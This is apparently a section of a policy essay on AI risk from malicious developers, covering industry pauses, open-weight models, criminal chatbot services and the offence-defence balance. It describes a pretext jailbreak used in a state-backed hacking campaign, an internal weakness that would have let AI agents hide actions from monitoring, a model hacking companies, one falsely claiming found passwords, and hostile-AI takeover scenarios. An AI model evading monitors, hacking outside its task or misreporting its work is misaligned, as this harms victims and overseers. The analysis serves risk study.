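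On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth. Nine days before the essay, OpenAI had released Astra, the product of its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

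If the race is a trust dilemma, public statements like these could still change what companies do, provided other companies believe them. But a company can endorse a slower pace and carry on as before. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

Anthropic therefore also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. These evaluators could check whether a rival's pause was real. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness that affected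 the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Companies that slow down together also take a legal risk. By 21 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI faced a lawsuit claiming that they had illegally coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying customers, as reported in Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whatever its merits, a lawsuit like this gives companies a reason to hold back separately, which is when each has most to fear from the others.

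In his November essay, Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Anthropic made the same argument about companies in its February policy. Amodei also wrote that voluntary measures were not enough and asked for binding law.

### Whether rivals followed or gained

When one company acted, rivals sometimes followed, but seldom with the same measure. Anthropic paused part of its training in August after first saying that its most capable models did not need a pause. When it delayed its next model in November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman responded within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The proposal concerned future systems and did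 not commit OpenAI to a similar delay.

It is harder to tell whether anyone gained from a competitor's pause. In the simulated races described earlier, a safe company with an unsafe rival loses almost everything. The real pauses lasted days or weeks, and no company has published figures showing how many customers it lost. Demand for AI was growing so fast that a small loss would have been hard to see. The companies also held back at different times, so their losses may have partly cancelled out. Still, Amodei considered six weeks a significant delay given the competition between American developers, and a company that had to wait a year might have fared much worse.

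The record probably makes the industry look more careful than it is. Most of what we know comes from the companies themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public during the summer. Companies can publish an essay about delaying a model, but they have little reason to disclose that they skipped a test. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

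Companies in a race have given up time or money for safety several times, so the competitive version of the sceptic's argument is too strong if it holds that they never will. They mostly did so for short periods, and usually when they also had something to lose by carrying on. There are so few cases, all within a few months of a serious scare, that nobody can say how long that willingness will last.

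A malicious developer has no reason to sign a letter or postpone a training run for the public's sake. Of the measures Anthropic announced in November, moving its sensitive models to isolated computers is the most likely to hinder him, because it makes their weights harder to steal.

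## How capable an AI system can a malicious developer obtain?

A malicious developer who cannot steal a leading company's model can still train one from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, or misuse a service that somebody else runs. The sceptic's fourth premise holds if any of these gives him a system powerful enough for what he wants to do.

### Training a model from scratch

The main cost of training is computing power, which researchers measure by the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates of this total for many models, along with a score that combines each model's results on a range of tests. We roughly estimated the prices in the table by assuming that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

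| Model | Release | Operations in training | Rough cost of computing | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5 million | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $690 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $92 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million | 148 |

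Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the prices leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

A gang that rented 1,000 of these chips would need about 40 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but under six months to repeat that of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The Kimi run would take about a quarter of the computing that GPT-4 needed and produce a much better model, so anyone willing to stay behind the leaders can use far less computing.

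A malicious developer with enough money still needs people who can assemble an enormous collection of text, keep the chips working together for months and find out why a training run has gone wrong. Few people can do this, and legitimate companies pay them very well. Some governments also limit who can buy the best chips.

Small models are much cheaper to train. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. At the same prices, the computing for one of these would cost about $30,000, assuming six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of text. They trained the models only until they could answer half the questions on a four-option biology test. They did not try to match the best models of that size, and a criminal could download a better one than theirs for free.

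*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) is one of the earliest papers on deliberately malevolent AI. It lists groups that might want to build it, including armies, governments, corporations, doomsday cults, criminals and people who want to die. Of these, only armies, governments and corporations could plausibly afford to train a leading model today. Premise 4 needs little argument for them, because a government that can build one of the world's best models does not depend on anyone else's.

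Pistono and Yampolskiy warned that open code could help people with little technical skill turn a safe AI product into a malevolent one, and they had no clear solution. They worried more about secrecy, since an oversight board cannot inspect a project it doesn't know about. Their paper is speculative and offers little evidence.

### Adapting an open-weight model

A malicious developer can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and often someone else has already done so. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have altered thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

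The hardware does not have to be expensive either. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year.

The best open-weight models need bigger computers but are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated how far they lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025.

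"Not clearly better" is a lenient test, because the open-weight model had to score higher in only 5 per cent of simulated re-scorings. If the test had required it to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months. The real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also withhold some of their best models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did several times in 2026, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results.

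A model's general ability is not the same as its ability to do harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It reports that the leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking skill, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. One is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours.

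AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it ran only a few of them. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. It is unclear whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

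Later tests suggest that they had not done so by the summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of a newer open-weight model by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

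The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The closed models' practical advantage for a criminal without special access is therefore smaller than these results suggest.

A single test can also make an open-weight model look better than it is. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Epoch AI combined several measures of hacking ability in October, GLM-5.3 only matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

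### What a few months are worth

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a closed model becomes good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, and its safeguards keep criminals from using this ability. If an open-weight model catches up after *L* months and defenders need *d* months to repair the flaws, attackers have *d* − *L* months to exploit them when *d* is greater than *L*. If repairs take eight months, a lag of four months leaves people exposed for four months, while a lag of ten months lets defenders finish two months before the open-weight model catches up.

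This assumes defenders can start work as soon as the closed model exists, so they need early access to it. It also means refusal training and filters on closed models can protect the public from malicious developers who never adopt them. These safeguards can delay such a developer from getting the ability until it is less useful, though they don't stop him from getting it eventually.

A pause by closed developers could shorten this period. If they all stopped for six weeks while open-weight developers carried on, a four-month lag would shrink by more than a third. It would shrink less if open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders' work.

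Some attackers can do harm without a model as capable as the best closed ones. Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Anyone who can work out what the code repairs can attack people who don't have the update yet, for instance through a malicious link. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

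These models are cheap to run. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four in the simulation, but an attacker could afford many failed runs at that price.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make safeguards difficult and expensive to remove. One promising method is to filter the data before training. Refusal training teaches a model not to share the dangerous knowledge it has, while filtering removes texts on dangerous subjects so that the model learns much less about them.

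O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their software looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest version removed all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the total. A gentler version passed some of them to a second program, which picked out those harmless enough to keep. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

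The filtered models contained far less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The filtering held up against as many as 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach the models the missing knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and no defence in the study withstood every attack.

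Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data worked better as models grew, even though a larger model might be able to work out missing facts from the texts that remain. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the trend held whether they removed individual words and word fragments or whole documents. With words and word fragments removed, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to 1/30 of the computing.

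However, that largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, while some current models have about a trillion. The evidence from bigger models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, although they suspect the results depend on how developers do the filtering.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for removing broad technical fields, but not narrow scientific topics or habits such as rudeness. Nobody yet knows how well it could work against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It wouldn't help against phishing, which requires only the ability to write ordinary emails.

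Filtering training data does not fit well with the sceptic's first premise, that a safeguard binds only those who adopt it. A company has to choose to filter its data, but its choice also hampers the people who later adapt its model, including those who would never have chosen to filter. However, a malicious developer can choose which model to start from, so if four of the five best open-weight developers filtered out dangerous biology, he would use the fifth one's model.

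### Misusing someone else's service

A malicious customer can use some of the best closed models for the price of a subscription and needs little technical skill to start. But the models run on the company's computers, where filters may block his requests and the company may notice what he is doing and close his account.

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, like GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's test, may not stop a persistent customer. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. The company can also ban the customer before the tenth attempt.

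The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. It got Claude to help by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

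Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Outsiders have had to rely mostly on the company's own report, though it is unflattering to Anthropic. The company's safeguards failed to stop the attack at the start, but they did let it end the attack later. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody could have cut off its access.

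That may already be happening. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The model behind the agents could have been open or closed, because an open-source agent can send its requests to a closed model.

Criminals who don't want to set up a model themselves can buy access from other criminals. WormGPT, which appeared on hacking forums in 2023, offered help with phishing emails and malicious software for roughly €100 a month. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced two later services of the same name, one to xAI's Grok and the other to Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

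This seems to be typical of the trade. Researchers at Indiana University examined 212 criminal services built on language models and identified only eight underlying models, some open-weight and some commercial. They estimated that one service took in about $28,000 in two months. Even if it kept that up for a year, it would earn less than half as much as the average nudify site in Indicator's analysis. Its buyers may make far more from the frauds they commit with it.

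Most people who sell criminal chatbots are selling convenient access to models that others paid to train, rather than developing AI as OpenAI or Z.ai does. xAI can cut off a service that runs on Grok, but Mistral can't do the same to one that runs on Mixtral, because anyone can download the model's weights and run their own copy.

### What a novice can do with a capable model

A model that passes a difficult test does not necessarily make its user dangerous, especially when the task involves physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading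 language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 could use only the internet.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without them. A difference of one person is too small to show whether the models helped.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62.

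Participants had trouble getting reliable answers because the models' output often included the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and a beginner can't easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

This is some evidence against the idea that a capable model is enough to make anyone a bioterrorist, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The laboratory tasks were also easier than a real attempt, since the researchers supplied the equipment and materials.

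The trial used models from mid-2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. By Epoch's estimates of the lag, anyone can now download models at least as capable overall as the ones these novices used, though they may not be as good at biology. The trial also included no trained biologists, who would already have the practical skills that most participants never acquired.

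## Can defence work against systems whose makers accept no limits?

The main reply to the sceptic is that a malicious developer who refuses every safeguard on its own system still faces external defences, such as software patches and fraud checks. The sceptic's fifth premise is that these defences won't be enough.

The offence-defence balance *k* is the number of pounds defenders need for each pound spent on attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that *k* often changes as both sides invest more, and that it tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later. If *k* were constant, doubling both budgets would not change who wins.

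### When both sides spend more

One of their examples is a border wall. An army can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of eastern fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, each at random, and the defenders fix whatever they find. On average, the attacker is left with *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. If the program has 100 flaws and both sides find equally many, the results are:

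| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

AI tools that make flaws easier to find move both sides down this table. They help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

The model assumes that the two sides search independently and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better, because they fix the ones the attacker would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might have this effect, and a case from 2026 fits their suggestion. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that the security firm Calif used AI to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and that another firm found them independently within days using a different company's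 model.

That is only one case. The model also assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it, which was far from true in 2026.

Defence does not always catch up with attack, even in theory. It does if defenders can protect any single point completely and can eventually afford to protect every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could meet the second condition against missiles. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor stops its missile nine times in ten. On average, ten missiles then produce one hit and 100 produce ten, so more spending on both sides always favours the attacker.

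### A hundred flaws

A single hit may be enough to sink the ship, and a single flaw may be enough to break into a company. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. A system has 100 flaws, and the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding each one unless the defenders fix it first. If they fix each flaw with probability *f*, the attacker finds at least one usable flaw with probability

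1 − (1 − 0.3(1 − *f*))^100.

The second column of the table gives the result when the attacker needs only one flaw, and the third when the attacker needs any three. In the last column, one flaw is enough to get in, but the attacker must then take five more steps, each with a 20 per cent chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out permanently.

| Chance that defenders fix each flaw first | One flaw is enough | Three flaws needed | One flaw, then five risky steps |
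|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 58% | 31% |
| 99% | 26% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 3% | Under 0.001% | 1% |

If an attack needs only one flaw to succeed, fixing 90 per cent of the flaws hardly helps. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few, so a defence can look like a failure until it is nearly complete. Making an attack need three flaws instead of one helps little until few flaws remain, and then it helps a great deal.

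Detection helps most when many flaws remain, but only if it ends the attack. If the attacker could start again with each of the other flaws he had found, his chance of success in the top row would be 63 per cent instead of 31.

More attackers make defence harder. If ten search independently, the 26 per cent in the second column rises to 62 per cent. The illustration also leaves out differences in how useful flaws are and how easy they are to fix.

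### Finding flaws and fixing them

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered programs that had to find and repair flaws in 54 million lines of code without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the programs together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent at the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Some press reports give lower percentages because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.

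The programs also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. According to CyberScoop, all 11 were in Java code. The programs patched none of the six real flaws in C, a language used in a lot of older and more basic software. In our illustration, a defender who fixed 68 per cent of the flaws would still almost certainly lose.

The search for software flaws improved much faster than the repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could check their own software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in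 an earlier version with an older model.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Many of these projects depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected many more repairs, but it admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

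Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic had withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. VulnCheck, a security company, later found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in open-source software, while its detailed list showed only 202. By October, Anthropic claimed that the Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners.

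In November, after Mozilla's repairs, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Either the earlier search had missed them or programmers had added them since. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders win only if they can find most of the flaws faster than new ones appear, and nobody yet knows whether Firefox has reached that point.

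### Giving defenders better tools

Open-weight models lag some months behind closed ones. AI companies can use that time to give defenders abilities that other customers don't have.

OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak. At its launch in May 2026, OpenAI said its security tool had already contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that the company added in August. "Blue" gives approved defenders a general model with fewer filters. "Red" gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer hacking tasks. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95 per cent of advanced hacking requests, compared with 2 per cent for the general model with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber also found a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which Google fixed,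 and over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which OpenAI was still working to get fixed.

Many defenders cannot pay for this. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others. ITPro reported that more than 30 open-source projects, including the Python programming language, had joined a related scheme to repair discovered flaws.

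Anthropic offers three levels of access to Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary customers, 46 for customers with the lowest level of special access, and none for customers at the next level. A safeguard against attackers can therefore hinder defenders too. Relaxing it for approved customers makes the approval process a target. The hackers who misused Claude in 2025 had told it that they worked for a security firm, and others will presumably try the same on the people who check applications.

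### Patches that arrive late

Attackers have so far exploited only a small share of the flaws defenders have found. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of the 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites Google's estimate that hackers had exploited about 0.2 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, and argues that defenders have at least a temporary advantage.

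Attacks on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, have also grown less than the number of disclosed flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that disclosures in 2026 passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). A later Google count, which *Examine Your Assumptions* reports second-hand, put the average at 11 a month in 2026, up from eight, with 22 in August alone. That jump could be chance or the start of a rise. These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed.

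Attackers don't need zero-days if people are slow to install updates, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, as we saw with Firefox. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in November 2026 Google described a system that turned such fixes into attacks without human help. The system compared versions of popular website software around the clock, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that had not yet updated. Google found it on an unprotected server, which also held data from its victims.

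Such attacks are inexpensive. OpenAI reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and turned them into 948 working attacks for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per attack, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). These attacks give full control of a machine to someone who already has limited access to it, so an intruder would first need to gain that access.

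Defenders also pay little for the computing. The Times Leader cites a Microsoft tool that checked suspected Linux flaws for $3.60 each. But somebody then has to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws Mythos found. So the price of AI alone is a poor guide to *k*.

Companies often take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, according to the Times Leader. It also cites a study that found they had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025. If an attacker needs one day to turn a patch into an attack and a company needs 30 to install it, the company is exposed for 29 days, no matter how the flaw was found. Automatic updates can shorten this, but hurried updates can also break systems. Hendrix and Faler mention outages at Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, among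 others, that reports have linked to the rush to patch.

The two PHP flaws show how hard it is to warn defenders without helping attackers. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the developers gave 18 hours' notice of the patch in October so people could prepare to install it. Somebody accidentally released a video of an attack, others used AI to work out how it was done, and the details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due. A security company then published its own fix six hours early. Governments told organisations to disconnect affected systems, and several European government websites went offline.

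Defenders sometimes act before attackers do. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks that finding the flaw may have stopped them.

### Screening for pathogens

Success against software flaws does not imply success against engineered pathogens. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, so their model does not show that defence against pathogens would eventually catch up.

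Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous viruses. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and several partners reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers updated it, and the new versions caught about 97 per cent of the redesigns most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and made no toxins, so they did not confirm which designs would have been harmful.

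The protection that a 3 per cent miss rate gives depends on what happens to someone whose order the software flags. If the company only refuses the order, and each attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of getting through, someone who submits 20 redesigned sequences has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one past the software. If the police come after the first flagged order, his chance of getting one through before they arrive is only 3 per cent, because his first order would have to succeed.

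Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes the same point about chatbots in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to avoid detection with every question. Barak adds that investigators can follow up weak signals, whereas a model that refused every doubtful question would annoy many honest biologists. Detection requires monitoring what people ask, which threatens their privacy. Monitoring is also impossible when the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, although he would still have to obtain DNA.

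Screening has gaps that no software can close. If nine in ten suppliers check their orders, a careful attacker will look for one that doesn't. This is worse for defenders than the example with 100 flaws, where the attacker had to find the gaps by luck. But a pathogen attack requires several steps to succeed, including growing the organism and releasing it, and defenders can interrupt any of them.

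Defenders can also limit the damage after a pathogen is released. Laboratories can detect an outbreak before doctors recognise it by looking for unfamiliar genetic sequences in waste water or patient samples. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier means about 1/32 as many people have caught the disease by then. That gives hospitals and vaccine makers a better start, but it doesn't help the people already infected, and it helps less if the pathogen spreads for weeks without symptoms.

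### Fraud and persuasion

Mythos Preview helped a bank, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a useful example of AI in defence, but we don't know how many other frauds the bank missed.

Fraud is difficult to detect because most payments are legitimate. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. If its software flags 95 of those and 1 per cent of the legitimate payments, or about 10,000, then fewer than one in a hundred flagged payments is fraudulent.

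That may still be worthwhile. If checking each alarm costs £5, the bank spends about £50,000. It saves £190,000 if the average fraud is £2,000, but only £19,000 if it is £200. A bank that counts only the money will therefore tend to stop large frauds and let small ones through, so a fraudster can send thousands of fake delivery notices for small amounts. As we saw with Meta, a company that bears little of its users' losses may also set its threshold for action very high.

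Some defences don't depend on recognising AI. If a caller asks for a large transfer, the bank can ring the customer back on the number it already has, so it doesn't matter how convincing the caller's voice was.

Persuasion is harder to stop because there is often no payment to hold. One approach is to detect machine-written text, but detectors have a poor record. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, six months after releasing it. In the company's tests, it recognised only 26 per cent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. Newer detectors may do better, but readers who know that a machine wrote a message still don't know whether it is true, since chatbots write plenty of honest messages and people can lie without their help.

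### Could defence hold against a superintelligence?

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, air filtering that slows the spread of disease, and tools that help people judge what is true. He preferred defences that do not concentrate power in one government or company. The idea fits the sceptic's first premise well, because people can install an air filter whether or not a malicious developer approves.

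In the same year, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed a more centralised approach, in which a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries would work on countermeasures against dangerous AI systems. With several laboratories, the effort could survive the failure of one, and no single laboratory could easily use its systems to seize power. Glasswing and Daybreak already do some of this work, but under the control of companies that also sell AI.

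Barak is more optimistic than either about systems that nobody has managed to restrain. He argues the damage they can do depends on their relative power. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other states are much stronger. A hostile superintelligence could likewise destroy humanity if it were the only one, but not if defenders had superintelligences running on far more computing power. AI may help attackers more than defenders, but Barak thinks this advantage is limited. He also thinks very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, and that the stronger defensive systems would discover new dangers first.

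The comparison with North Korea is imperfect because the threat of retaliation restrains a government that wants to survive, but not a saboteur who wants to die. A large advantage in resources also helps less when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as with the missiles. Even if Barak is right that defenders would discover new dangers first, they would still have to act on them, and in 2026 they were slow to do that even with ordinary software.

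A forum post, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* by otto.barten and Martin (2025), raises another objection, that defenders have to obey the law. The post is a weak source. It offers no measurements, and otto.barten confirmed that AI had helped write parts of it, though he estimated that about half was free of AI assistance and vouched for the whole. The legal argument can still be judged on its merits.

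A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights over anyone else's. Police usually have to wait until someone breaks the law and can act only on their own territory. An army can act abroad but may start a war. A hostile AI, by contrast, could spread to any server it managed to hack and pay people with stolen money. According to the post, defenders have advantages too, such as legitimate funds, public trust and help from the authorities.

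This matters most when defenders want to shut down somebody else's system, because nobody needs special permission to update their own software or filter their own air. The post's other main argument is harder to answer. If an AI can take over by winning in any one area, strong defences elsewhere do not help. For example, if humanity had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding out in each of five areas, such as computer security and biology, its chance of holding out in all five would be only 59 per cent.

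Seth Herd, who wrote *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, commented under the post that Buterin's kind of defence might work against AGI but not against a system that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects it to improve safety for months or years, which he thinks could still be crucial.

The blogger dynomight considers a more ambitious defence, a guardian AI that protects everyone from dangerous ones. Many ways of making the guardian safe would also make it worse at protecting people. If it can only answer questions, it cannot stop an attack. If it waits for orders, it will lose to a system that acts for itself. If its makers shut it off from the outside world, it cannot stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. Any restriction that makes the guardian slower or less clever is a safety tax on the defender, and it leaves an opening for somebody who builds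 an AI without it.

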